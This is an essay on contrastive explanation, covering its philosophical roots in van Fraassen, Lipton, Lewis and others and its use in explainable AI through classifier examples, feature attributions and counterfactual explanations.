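# Contrastive explanation in artificial intelligence: its origins in philosophy and its use in machine learning

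## What is a contrastive explanation of an AI decision?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" by citing what made the difference between P, which occurred, and Q, which did not. Philosophers developed the idea from the 1970s on. In the late 2010s, the computer scientist Tim Miller did much to bring it into explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) imagines a program that sorts pictures of animals by species and labels one picture of a crow "crow".

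Suppose someone asks why a program labelled a picture "crow". A reasonable answer would list the things in the picture that fit a crow, such as its beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If the person instead asks why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", most of that list doesn't help. Magpies also have beaks, feathers, wings and feet, and the person asking already accepts that the picture shows a bird. The useful answer is how the two birds differ. A magpie has white colouring, and the bird in the picture has none.

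The label "crow" is the fact, the outcome that occurred and that someone wants explained. "Magpie" is the foil, the alternative that did not occur. The remark about white colouring is the contrastive explanation. Miller takes this form of explanation from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose Difference Condition requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no corresponding event in the history of the foil's not occurring.

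The answer depends on the foil. If the question were "Why crow rather than emu?", the lack of white would explain nothing, since emus are not white either, and the answer would probably start with size. Miller notes that people are less likely to ask this question, because the foils they have in mind tend to resemble the fact. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses the example of a company that hires a candidate. Her application is a cause of the hiring, but it does not answer "Why hire her rather than not hire her?", because the company could not have rejected her unless she had applied. If the foil is hiring a rival, the answer also leaves out whatever the two candidates share, such as a degree.

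People also contrast a fact with something that actually happened in another case. For example, a user might ask why the program labelled this picture "crow" but yesterday's picture "magpie". Miller, following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, calls the second outcome a surrogate. The answer lies in a difference between the two pictures, or between two versions of the program if someone updated it overnight.

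### Classifiers, and why people cannot simply read them

Miller's program is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It works from properties of the input called features. For a loan application, these might be income, existing debts and years in the current job. For a picture, they are the colour values of the pixels. People don't want pixel values as an explanation of why a picture was classified as a crow, so whoever explains the output has to connect human descriptions such as "beak" and "white colouring" with those values.

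Many classifiers score every class and return the class with the highest score as the label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave a picture of an acoustic guitar to Inception, an image classifier from Google. The scores were 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", so the label was wrong by a fairly narrow margin. That label, "electric guitar", is the fact. Most people would choose "acoustic guitar" as the foil, though "Labrador" would also be legitimate.

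Some classifiers are simple enough to understand by reading their rules. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes one that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid. It adds the room temperature to the extra warmth from a heater and returns "liquid" if the sum is between 0 and 100 degrees Celsius. Anyone who knows this rule needs no further explanation of the output. More generally, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a complex model cannot be, because people do not understand it.

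Large models are complex in this sense because nobody writes their rules. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) over many examples until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Anyone who has the model can look at its parameters, but there are far too many of them, and a single one means little by itself. A language model with seven billion parameters is small by today's standards, yet reading them out at one per second, day and night, would take more than 220 years.

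*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that no explanation of a good model in a complex setting can be both short and complete. A complete explanation is one from which a reader could work out everything the model would do. The proof relates the length of that explanation to the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts, and to the complexity of the task, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from a given input, averaged over the inputs and outputs that occur. The length of the explanation plus the average logarithm of the perplexity must be at least the complexity of the task, give or take small terms. If the task is complex and the model predicts well, the explanation has to be long, and nobody can take in an explanation beyond a certain length.

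The theorem is about explanations that cover a model's whole behaviour. It allows short explanations of single decisions, provided that people accept that these are incomplete. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. Someone still has to choose those parts, and a foil helps them do so. Naming "magpie" in the question is enough to show that the explanation should mention colour and leave out the beak and wings.

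### Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

Two kinds of explanation are especially common in machine learning. One of them, feature attribution, gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a widely used method of this kind. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, chooses scores that add up to the model's output for the case being explained minus its average output. If a model gives applicants an average 70 per cent chance of repaying a loan and gives this applicant 40 per cent, the scores add up to minus 30 percentage points.

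A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses an applicant a loan because her income is £30,000, and tells her that she would have been given the loan with an income of £45,000. The bank can find this out by trying other inputs, without knowing how the model works internally.

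Feature attributions have the same problem that Miller's crow illustrates. When there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately. For "electric guitar" it highlighted the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues offer this as insight into why the classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. But acoustic guitars also have fretboards. Something about this particular fretboard may have favoured "electric" over "acoustic", but the highlighting doesn't show whether it did. This is a unilateral explanation, meaning one that supports the given output without comparing it with any alternative. SHAP does make a comparison, but with the model's average output, which few people asking about a guitar have in mind.

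This problem mostly disappears when there are only two classes. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom. Because evidence for "wolf" is also evidence against "husky" here, "because of the snow" answers "Why wolf?" and "Why wolf rather than husky?" equally well. The distinction between unilateral and contrastive explanation therefore matters most for systems with many possible outputs.

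Counterfactual explanations are more closely related to contrastive ones, and writers often confuse the two, partly because some authors use "counterfactual" for the outcome that did not occur and others for the cause that did not. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, Miller (2018) calls the outcome the foil and keeps "counterfactual" for the cause. In machine learning, this means that a foil is always an alternative output and a counterfactual is always an altered input. In the loan case, the foil is the offer of a loan and the counterfactual is the application with an income of £45,000. In the bird case, the foil is the label "magpie", and one counterfactual is the same picture with white colouring painted onto the bird.

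Contrastive and counterfactual explanations overlap when a counterfactual explanation targets a particular foil. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of automated homes and offices, defines its explanations as containing the smallest change that would have produced a specific foil instead of the fact. Such a change usually points to something that made the difference. The overlap is only partial because several changes, such as a higher income or smaller debts, might each have secured the loan, and a counterfactual explanation can report any one of them. A question about a surrogate also needs no altered input, because it compares two cases that both exist.

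The technical literature uses the term "contrastive explanation" in several ways. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) notes that "contrastive" and "counterfactual" are not synonyms, although many authors treat them as such. State and colleagues use "contrastive explanation" for what most of the field calls a counterfactual explanation, to avoid confusion with counterfactuals in statistics. Researchers who compute explanations by formal logic use the term differently again. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) define a contrastive explanation as a set of features whose change can alter the output while all other features stay fixed, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that property.

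In a loan version of their abstract worked example, a bank lends to anyone who has both a job and a deposit, and to anyone who has a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has a job but neither a deposit nor a guarantor. In the logicians' sense, the refusal has two contrastive explanations, the missing deposit and the missing guarantor, because supplying either one would have been enough to get the loan. This is close to Miller's usage when there are only two possible outputs. With more than two, however, the definition accepts a change to any other output, regardless of which foil the questioner has in mind.

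### Who wants the explanation

How good an explanation is depends on what its recipient has to do next. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) groups the people involved with an AI system by their goals, as developers, operators, validators and subjects. Developers can inspect the model, run experiments on it and retrain it, so they have other ways to learn about it. The other groups depend far more on explanations, and each needs something different from them.

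Operators are the people who receive AI advice and decide whether to follow it, such as a doctor using a diagnostic system or a loan officer using a credit model. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) calls them decision makers and describes them as a buffer between the system's recommendations and more vulnerable people. The foil will often be the operator's own opinion. For example, a doctor who suspects a cold wants to know why the system suggests flu instead. An explanation helps her if she then follows good advice and rejects bad advice. If it merely makes every output more convincing, it adds to overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

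Decision subjects are the people about whom an AI system, or a person using one, makes a decision. For them the decision is usually in the past. Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation could help such a person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. The last of these is recourse. It differs a good deal from contestability, which is the ability to challenge a past decision as mistaken and have it reversed. The sentence about £45,000 is useful for recourse. It also helps the applicant challenge the decision if she earned £46,000 and the bank had the wrong figure on file. But if £30,000 is correct and she objects that the bank set the threshold too high, she learns the threshold from the sentence but gets no argument against it.

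Auditors look for unfairness, risk and breaches of rules. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* calls them "validators", a group that also includes compliance officers. They are examining the model, so a single decision interests them mainly as a sample of many. Questions about surrogates suit this work, such as why the bank refused one applicant but accepted another whose finances look similar.

The wolf and husky classifier suggests how explanations might help an auditor. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be relying on. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect is large, but the test was easy. The students had all taken a course in machine learning, the researchers had planted a single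 obvious flaw, and the ten pictures included a husky on snow and a wolf without it, both mislabelled. Working auditors have to decide for themselves which cases to compare.

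## What does "rather than Q" add to a why-question?

Miller's crow example depends on an older and much broader claim, that people always explain a contrast and never an event on its own. The usual illustration is a story in which the American bank robber Willie Sutton is asked why he robs banks and replies that that is where the money is. *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, notes that the story is apocryphal and that the questioner is a priest in one version and a reporter in others.

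Alan Garfinkel used the version with the priest in his book *Forms of Explanation* (1981). The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading an honest life. Sutton's reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, such as grocers' shops, so it doesn't answer the priest's question. The words "Why do you rob banks?" can express either question, and the two differ only in their foil.

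Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, uses the name contrastivism for the view that every explanandum (the thing to be explained) has the form "P rather than Q". Contrastivists say that if a question names no foil, the context supplies one.

### Van Fraassen's analysis

The most detailed version of the claim comes from Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*. He credits the basic point to Bengt Hansson, who circulated an unpublished manuscript on it in 1974. In van Fraassen's example, someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam rather than someone else ate it, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a reasonable answer if the foil is giving the apple back, but a poor one if the foil is another fruit, which would have filled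 him just as well.

Van Fraassen represents a why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the statement that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of statements containing P (the fact) and its alternatives (the foils). R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. For example, "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" can be answered by saying that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Both answers have the same foil, that the blood doesn't circulate, but the first suits a questioner who wants a cause and the second suits one who wants a function. A question can therefore be ambiguous even when its contrast is fully stated.

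A direct answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". Anyone who gives it is committed to the truth of P, the falsity of every other member of X, and the truth of A, where A must bear the relation R to P and X. It follows that a why-question has three presuppositions:

- P is true.
- No other member of X is true.
- At least one true statement bears R to P and X.

If someone asks why a program chose "crow" rather than "magpie" when it chose "magpie", the right response is to correct the question. Van Fraassen adds that a why-question arises in a conversation only if what the participants already accept implies that P is true and its alternatives are false, and does not rule out every possible answer.

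The contrast class can also determine whether a why-question has an answer. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in some of them. A mother asks why her eldest son has it. If she is comparing him with her other sons, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If she is comparing him with the other members of his country club, who all had untreated syphilis too, that doesn't explain why he developed paresis and they didn't, and there may be no other answer.

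It is harder to say what makes one answer better than another. Hansson proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, P is more probable than the members of X are on average. By this test, taking vitamin C explains why someone got over a cold rather than staying ill, even if vitamin C has no effect on colds, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers.

Van Fraassen looks instead at how far A moves probability towards P and away from its alternatives. He imagines 1,000 possible outcomes. Before the answer, the outcome that occurred and nine others each have a probability of 9.9 per cent. Afterwards, the outcome that occurred has a probability of 9.0 per cent and each of the other 999 has about 0.09 per cent. The fact is now about a hundred times as probable as any single foil, whereas before, nine of the foils were just as probable as the fact. So an answer can favour a fact over its foils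 even while making the fact itself slightly less probable. Van Fraassen gives no exact measure of favouring, and he says he is less confident of this part of the theory than of the rest.

### The objection that anything can be relevant

Kitcher and Salmon (1987) objected that the theory puts no limits on R. If R is astral influence, a true description of where the stars and planets were on 22 November 1963 counts as an answer to why John F. Kennedy died that day rather than on another day that year. For any two true statements, one could define a relation under which the first explains the second, so under the theory almost anything can explain almost anything.

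Lloyd and Anderson (1993) reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that this is a misreading, as Alan Richardson had argued before them. Van Fraassen writes that only scientifically relevant factors can be relevant to an explanation, and that context then selects among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so the proper response is to reject the Kennedy question. This seems right as a defence of what van Fraassen wrote, since the passage is explicit.

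However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that this defence relies mostly on accepted science to separate explanations from everything else. Scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains some phenomenon, and van Fraassen's account gives them no way to settle this. Kitcher and Salmon also argue that any adequate limit on R would commit him to the view, which he rejects, that theories have an objective merit beyond fitting what people can observe. He would probably answer that nobody else has a satisfactory general account of relevance either.

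None of this counts against the contrast class. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, traditional theories of explanation can easily accommodate the idea that people's interests determine which contrast they want explained. Those theories are harder to reconcile with the idea that interests also determine whether a given answer explains it. A philosopher can keep X but replace R with a more objective relation such as causation, as Lipton does with his Difference Condition.

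### Can the contrast be removed?

Some philosophers agree that people ask contrastive questions but deny that contrasts are a special kind of explanandum. Dennis Temple (1988) held that "Why P rather than Q?" amounts to "Why P and not Q?", which we answer by explaining why P happened and why Q didn't. David-Hillel Ruben (1987), as Gijsbers describes his account, took the explanandum to be that P happened and that P's happening prevented Q. He later allowed other connections between P and Q besides prevention. If either of them is right, a theory of how to explain ordinary facts will also cover contrasts, and "rather than Q" only adds another fact to explain.

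Temple's proposal has a problem when P and Q cannot both happen. P then implies not-Q, so "P and not Q" is equivalent to P, and the foil adds nothing. "Why crow rather than magpie?" and "Why crow rather than emu?" would then be the same question. In an example from Lipton's *Making a Difference*, Johnson wins a race at high altitude. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, who runs badly in thin air, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* makes a similar point about the American election of 2016. Winning a majority of the electoral votes explains why Trump became president, but someone who asks why Trump rather than Clinton became president wants to know why he rather than Clinton won that majority.

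Ruben's version has difficulty with foils that are compatible with the fact. Suppose Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, provided that Jones never had syphilis. But Smith's syphilis did not prevent Jones from getting paresis. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, treats such a question as two contrastive questions, why Smith fell ill rather than staying healthy and why Jones stayed healthy rather than falling ill. One generalisation about syphilis and paresis answers both. On this reading, Jones's good health is what Miller calls a surrogate.

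Lipton's main argument against these reductions uses the example of his going to see *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also playing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. It may not explain why he went to *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. So explaining a contrast does not have to include explaining the fact.

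The argument also applies to the more elaborate account in Michael Strevens's *Depth* (2008). Strevens asks for a causal explanation of P and a model of the most likely way for Q to have happened. Every actual event that conflicts with the model must be a cause of P. This account connects the fact and the foil much more closely than Temple's does, but it still requires an explanation of P, which Lipton says a contrastive explanation doesn't need.

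John Carroll, who defends a view like Temple's, replied in 1997 that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. This is hard to accept, because a preference only ranks the options. In his 2011 thesis, Gijsbers imagines a man who hates contemporary plays and hates older ones even more. His preference explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but it would be bizarre to say it explains why he went to *Jumpers*, since he could have stayed at home.

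Lipton also thinks that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. He says that being in the mood for a philosophical play might explain why he went to *Jumpers*, but not why he chose it over *Candide*, which is also philosophical. Gijsbers thinks that if two philosophical plays were on that night, the mood is relevant to why Lipton went to *Jumpers* but does not yet explain it. They disagree about how much an explanation has to rule out. This does not affect Lipton's case against the reductions, which requires only that contrasts are sometimes easier to explain.

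Christopher Hitchcock (1999) offers the reductionists a defence. He holds that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while assuming that either P or Q happened. Given that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his taste for contemporary ones is enough to explain which one he chose. Gijsbers regards this as the kind of reduction that can survive Lipton's argument. It is doubtful, though, that this approach removes the contrast. Shan questions whether an explanation that depends on such an assumption is still non-contrastive, and Gijsbers had argued in his thesis that a contrastive question differs from a plain one precisely in allowing us to assume "P or Q".

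The best account of what "rather than Q" adds to "Why P?" is that it lets the person answering leave out whatever explains why the outcome was either P or Q. In the crow example, that is everything the two birds have in common.

It also follows that some foils require more explanation than others. According to Gijsbers, an explanation that works for a broad foil also works for any narrower foil that falls under it. Whatever explains why a man went to the theatre rather than reading a book also explains why he went rather than reading a particular novel. The broadest possible foil is not-P. An explanation of why a program chose "crow" rather than any other label has to cover the magpie, the emu and every other label on its list. When there are only two labels, as with the wolves and huskies, the broadest and narrowest foils are the same.

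### Is every why-question contrastive?

Opponents of contrastivism have tried to find a why-question without a foil. Paul Humphreys and, following him, Paul Markwick suggested that someone might ask why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it burned green rather than red. This example is not very strong, because the other colours are an obvious contrast class. Gijsbers therefore imagines someone who asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every contrast suggested, such as green rather than yellow, or a flame rather than some other green object.

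A contrastivist can still rewrite the question as "Why is there a green flame here rather than not?" Strevens argues that this changes the question. In Shan's simplified version of his argument, explaining why P rather than not-P requires explaining why not-P failed to happen, whereas explaining P does not. This version is unconvincing, since not-P failing to happen is the same thing as P happening.

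Ruben made a better complaint when he called the longer wording "a tedious pleonasm", and the theatre example shows why. "Rather than Q" is useful because it allows one to assume "P or Q", whereas "rather than not-P" allows one to assume only "P or not-P", which is always true and so rules nothing out. Gijsbers recommended the rewriting in 2011 because it gives all explananda the same form, but by 2018 he regarded it as an ad hoc way to save contrastivism.

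His later view is that each side is partly right. A question with no real foil asks for everything that made a difference to P, and a contrastive explanation is a fragment of the answer. Nobody ever gives the whole answer. It would resemble what Peter Railton called an ideal explanatory text, which for a single event would cover its entire causal history. The immediate causes are often not enough, as Gijsbers shows with an example borrowed from Gerhard Schurz. A man looks out of his third-floor window and sees his colleague Peter falling past. He learns that a second earlier Peter was falling past the fifth floor, with nothing in the way to stop him. These facts and the laws of physics guarantee that Peter would pass the third floor, but the man is almost as puzzled as before, because he wants to know why Peter is not safely inside.

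Even that contrastive question has no complete answer, since one could always list more things that made a difference. Gijsbers concludes that both sides must accept partial answers and now disagree only about what counts as an explanation.

Van Fraassen had already rejected the idea that contrastive explanations are parts of a complete one. He argues that an omniscient being with no particular interests would never ask why anything happened, and so would have all the information but no explanations. He also doubts that partial answers can always be combined. After a fatal car crash, a planner blames the tall shrubbery at the turning and takes the state of the car as given, while a mechanic blames the brakes and takes the road as given. One cannot hold the car fixed and vary it at the same time. Still, a full causal account of the crash would support both the claim that clearing the shrubbery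 would have prevented the death and the claim that better brakes would have. Whether to call such an account an explanation looks like the verbal dispute that Gijsbers describes.

Shan has two objections to the reconciliation. First, if nobody can ever give a non-contrastive explanation, it is unclear why philosophers should keep the category. Second, if people usually want to know why this cause rather than that one produced P rather than Q, the simple form "P rather than Q" is also inadequate. The first objection is fair. The second attributes to Gijsbers a view he denies, since he says that people seldom know which causes to ask about and normally ask more open questions.

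Khalifa, a self-described "card-carrying explanatory contrastivist", is among those who still defend the strong claim that every why-question has a foil. But that claim is either false, because of questions like the one about the green flame, or true only in the sense that anyone can add "rather than not" to a question without changing it. Petri Ylikoski's more modest version is easier to defend. According to Shan, Ylikoski holds that one can analyse every explanandum as a contrast and that doing so is more fruitful than the alternative.

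Lipton gives a reason to expect that adding "rather than Q" makes a why-question easier to answer. Asking what made the difference between P and not-P means asking how things would have been earlier if P had not happened, and such questions rarely have a definite answer. If Johnson had not won his race, perhaps he would have trained less, fallen ill, or stayed at home. When we ask why he won rather than Christie, most of these possibilities no longer matter, and we can start by comparing the two runners.

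Miller adopted the strong claim for explainable AI, but the crow example depends on only two weaker claims, both of which hold. The first is that changing the foil can change which answer is correct. The second is that a person can explain why a program chose "crow" rather than "magpie" without being able to explain everything that led it to "crow".

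## Which differences between fact and foil explain?

In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis uses a car crash to show how many causes an event has. The road is icy, the corner is blind, one tyre is bald, the driver is drunk, and another car is coming the other way. Each of these causes has causes of its own, so the crash also depended on the building of the road, the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Nobody could give all of it, so anyone who explains the crash has to choose what to include, and a foil is one way for the questioner to show which part she wants.

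### The burned barn and other barns

Germund Hesslow called this the problem of causal selection, in his chapter of that name in *Contemporary Science and Natural Explanation* (Hilton, 1988). He thought that people solve it by comparing the thing they want to explain with something else. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, describes Hesslow's example of a barn that catches fire. One natural comparison is with other barns of similar materials, position and use, most of which have never burned. A factor then explains the fire only if it is one of the causes and the other barns lack it. If someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay, the cigarette meets both conditions. The oxygen in the air fails the second, because the other barns have just as much of it.

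Lipton argues that the same cause may explain an event for one person and not for another. The cigarette's being a change, while the oxygen was there all along, therefore cannot fully account for why the cigarette explains the fire and the oxygen does not. In an example from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, an Indian peasant blames a famine on the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames it on the government's failure to stock enough food. Their explanations differ because the peasant is comparing this year with other years, while the official is comparing India with other countries.

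Hesslow listed five sources for such a comparison: similar cases, the same object at an earlier time, the ideal case in a theory (such as a perfect market or a healthy organism), what somebody expected, and how somebody ought to have acted. The choice affects the explanation. If the farmer had kept petrol in the barn for years, the petrol might explain why this barn burned and others did not, but it would not explain why the barn burned today rather than last month. Ylikoski adds that all five comparisons start from something abnormal or unexpected. Scientists also ask about normal cases, such as why grass is green rather than red.

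### Histories that never happened

Often the questioner wants to compare what happened with something that never did. Lewis's rule for such cases is that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one gives information about the causal history of P that would not also have applied to the history of Q if Q had happened instead.

Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. If he had gone to one of the other cities, that invitation would presumably have played no part. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather, nice scenery and plenty of trains was also a cause of his visit. But it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the other cities, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne rather than to one of them.

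The rule also gives the right answers about Johnson's race at high altitude. The altitude would have helped cause a win by Williams but not one by Christie, so it explains only why Johnson beat Christie.

Lipton objects that the rule allows causes that do not explain the contrast. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would not explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford. But it would still satisfy the rule, because an invitation from Monash would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

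One could try to repair the rule by applying it to kinds of cause, asking whether any invitation would have been among the causes of a visit to Oxford. This gives the right answer when both universities invite Lewis, but the wrong one when only Monash does. If Lewis never travels without an invitation, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so the repaired rule wrongly excludes Monash's invitation as an explanation.

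The problem is worse when P and Q could both have happened. If neither India nor Egypt had food reserves, India's lack of them does not explain why India rather than Egypt had a famine. It still passes the original test, because India's lack of reserves would not have been a cause of a famine in Egypt.

### Lipton's Difference Condition

Lipton instead looks for a difference in what actually happened. Q did not occur, so it has no history, but its failure to occur does have one. His Difference Condition requires an explanation to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Lipton models this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. If the two cases differ in only one possible cause, which is present in the first and absent from the second, she can infer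 that it is a cause of the effect.

The Difference Condition gives the right answer about the invitations. The letter from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford if Oxford sent no letter, but not if Oxford sent one too. Likewise, if Johnson took steroids, they explain why he won rather than Christie only if Christie took none.

The altitude is harder to accommodate under Lipton's rule than under Lewis's. Christie ran in the same thin air as Johnson, so the altitude belongs to both histories and fails the Difference Condition. One would have to cite Johnson's ability to cope with thin air instead.

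Elliott Sober gives other examples of this kind in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Theories*. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it did not land tails. Willie Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the sweet shop because he thought the bank had more money and he wanted as much as he could get. In both examples, one cause explains why the fact occurred and why the foil did not, and the explanation does not depend on the absence of a second event. Sober concludes that the Difference Condition fits some contrastive explanations but is not required for all of them.

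Lipton saw part of this problem himself. He writes that his rule works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. Mercury rises in a thermometer rather than falling because the temperature rose, and a particle swerves rather than moving in a straight line because it passed through a field. In both examples the cause clearly made the difference, but there is only one thermometer and one particle. He also left open what to do when there are several differences, some favouring the fact and some the foil, as is usual outside textbooks.

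For single cases, he suggests asking how things would have been earlier if the fact had not occurred, while holding fixed whatever the fact and the foil have in common, even if the questioner doesn't know everything they share. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full explanation, in which the laws of nature and the circumstances together guarantee the smoke. The explanation may not help him repair the car, because many of the causes of the smoke also make the engine run. If he asks why the car is smoking rather than running normally, the answer leaves those causes out.

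### Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?

Smith's syphilis satisfies the Difference Condition because it is a cause of his paresis and nothing corresponds to it in the history of Jones, who never had syphilis. It also satisfies Lewis's rule, but it would still do so if Jones had had syphilis too, and then it would not explain why Smith rather than Jones had paresis.

Few people with untreated syphilis get paresis. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation was long the leading one, held that a hypothesis cannot explain an event to which it gives a probability below one half. On that view, Smith's syphilis does not explain why he got paresis. But it still seems to explain why he rather than Jones got it, since Jones did not have syphilis and so could not get paresis.

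Gijsbers splits the question into one about Smith's illness and one about Jones's health, so he cannot accept that the contrast is easier to explain than either half. He thinks syphilis does explain Smith's paresis, even though it rarely leads to paresis. For those who disagree, he offers a weaker rule, under which explaining one half of the contrast is enough if the same generalisation leaves room for an explanation of the other. Nobody gets paresis without syphilis, which explains Jones's health, and Smith's syphilis is at least consistent with his paresis. The weaker rule fits the case, but the explanation it allows is mostly about why Jones is healthy, not why Smith is ill.

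Christopher Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that anyone who accepts explanations of chance events should accept contrastive explanations of them as well. As Sober sets out his account, one assumes that exactly one of P and Q happened. A factor X is relevant to "Why P rather than Q?" if it changes the probability that the one that happened was P:

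Pr(P | X, and exactly one of P and Q) ≠ Pr(P | exactly one of P and Q)

If exactly one of the two men has paresis and we know nothing that sets them apart, the probability that it is Smith is 50 per cent. Learning that only Smith had syphilis raises it to 100 per cent. The small chance that syphilis leads to paresis does not affect this result, which is why the contrast is much easier to explain than the illness.

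However, a factor can be relevant in this sense without explaining a contrast. Suppose we already know that Jones had untreated syphilis, that one man in ten has it, that it leads to paresis one time in ten, and that the two men's illnesses are independent. If exactly one of them has paresis, the probability that it is Smith is about 8 per cent. When we learn that Smith had syphilis too, that probability rises to 50 per cent. His syphilis therefore counts as relevant even though Jones also had it. Lipton objected to the same result in Lewis's account.

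Sober makes this criticism in a general form, arguing that an explanation of a contrast must cite something that distinguishes P from Q. On his account, the explanation X must describe what caused P and what prevented Q, and it must make P more probable than Q. If both men had syphilis, they had the same chance of paresis, so the contrast has no explanation. If only Smith had it, his chance was one in ten and Jones's was zero, so Smith's syphilis explains the contrast. This seems the best treatment of the case because it gives the right answer in both versions without requiring that Smith's paresis was likely.

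None of this explains why Smith got paresis when most people with syphilis do not. If that is pure chance, Lewis thinks the question has no answer, because the actual outcome has the same history that the other outcome would have had. He says this holds whatever the probabilities are. So if the coin toss was a matter of chance, he, unlike Sober, would not accept the coin's bias as an explanation of why it landed heads rather than tails.

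But Sober also argues that if someone draws a green ball at random from an urn in which 20 per cent of the balls are green and the rest are red, the mixture explains why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red. Ylikoski rejects probabilistic versions of contrastive explanation, but allows that a factor which merely makes the fact more probable can be part of an explanation.

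### Explaining by what did not happen

The Difference Condition depends on the idea of a corresponding event, which Lipton does not define. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis in 1979, but that does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton admits that he has no principled way of saying why it does not.

A similar difficulty arises when an event is missing from the history of the fact. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) gives the example of Clover, who forgets to put the milk back in the fridge. The milk goes off, and her forgetting explains why. But the milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, and nobody thinks the Queen's failure to do so explains anything. The many absences problem is to say which of the countless things that did not happen explain the fact.

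Lipton's wording of the Difference Condition does not allow for Clover's omission, because it requires a cause that is present in the history of the fact. Lavelle and colleagues first add the option of citing instead an event that is absent from the history of P and present in the history of not-Q. In their example, twin brothers Roger and Giles go to sea, and only Roger gets scurvy, because Giles ate fresh fruit and vegetables and Roger did not.

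They then point out that any contrast can be reversed. If a man's strength as a swimmer explains why he, rather than his friend, went into the water to help someone in trouble, the friend's weakness as a swimmer explains why the friend stayed on the beach. A contrastive explanation therefore connects a difference in outcomes with a difference in their histories, and the absence can be in the history of either the fact or the foil.

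This allows Clover's omission as an explanation but does not yet rule out the Queen's. Lavelle and colleagues rule hers out with a more definite foil. When Daisy's houseplant dies because she did not water it, the foil is that Daisy looks after the plant without outside help and it survives. Nobody else waters the plant in the foil either, so nobody else's failure to water it differs between fact and foil. If Daisy had a housekeeper, the foil might include his help, and then his failure could explain the plant's death.

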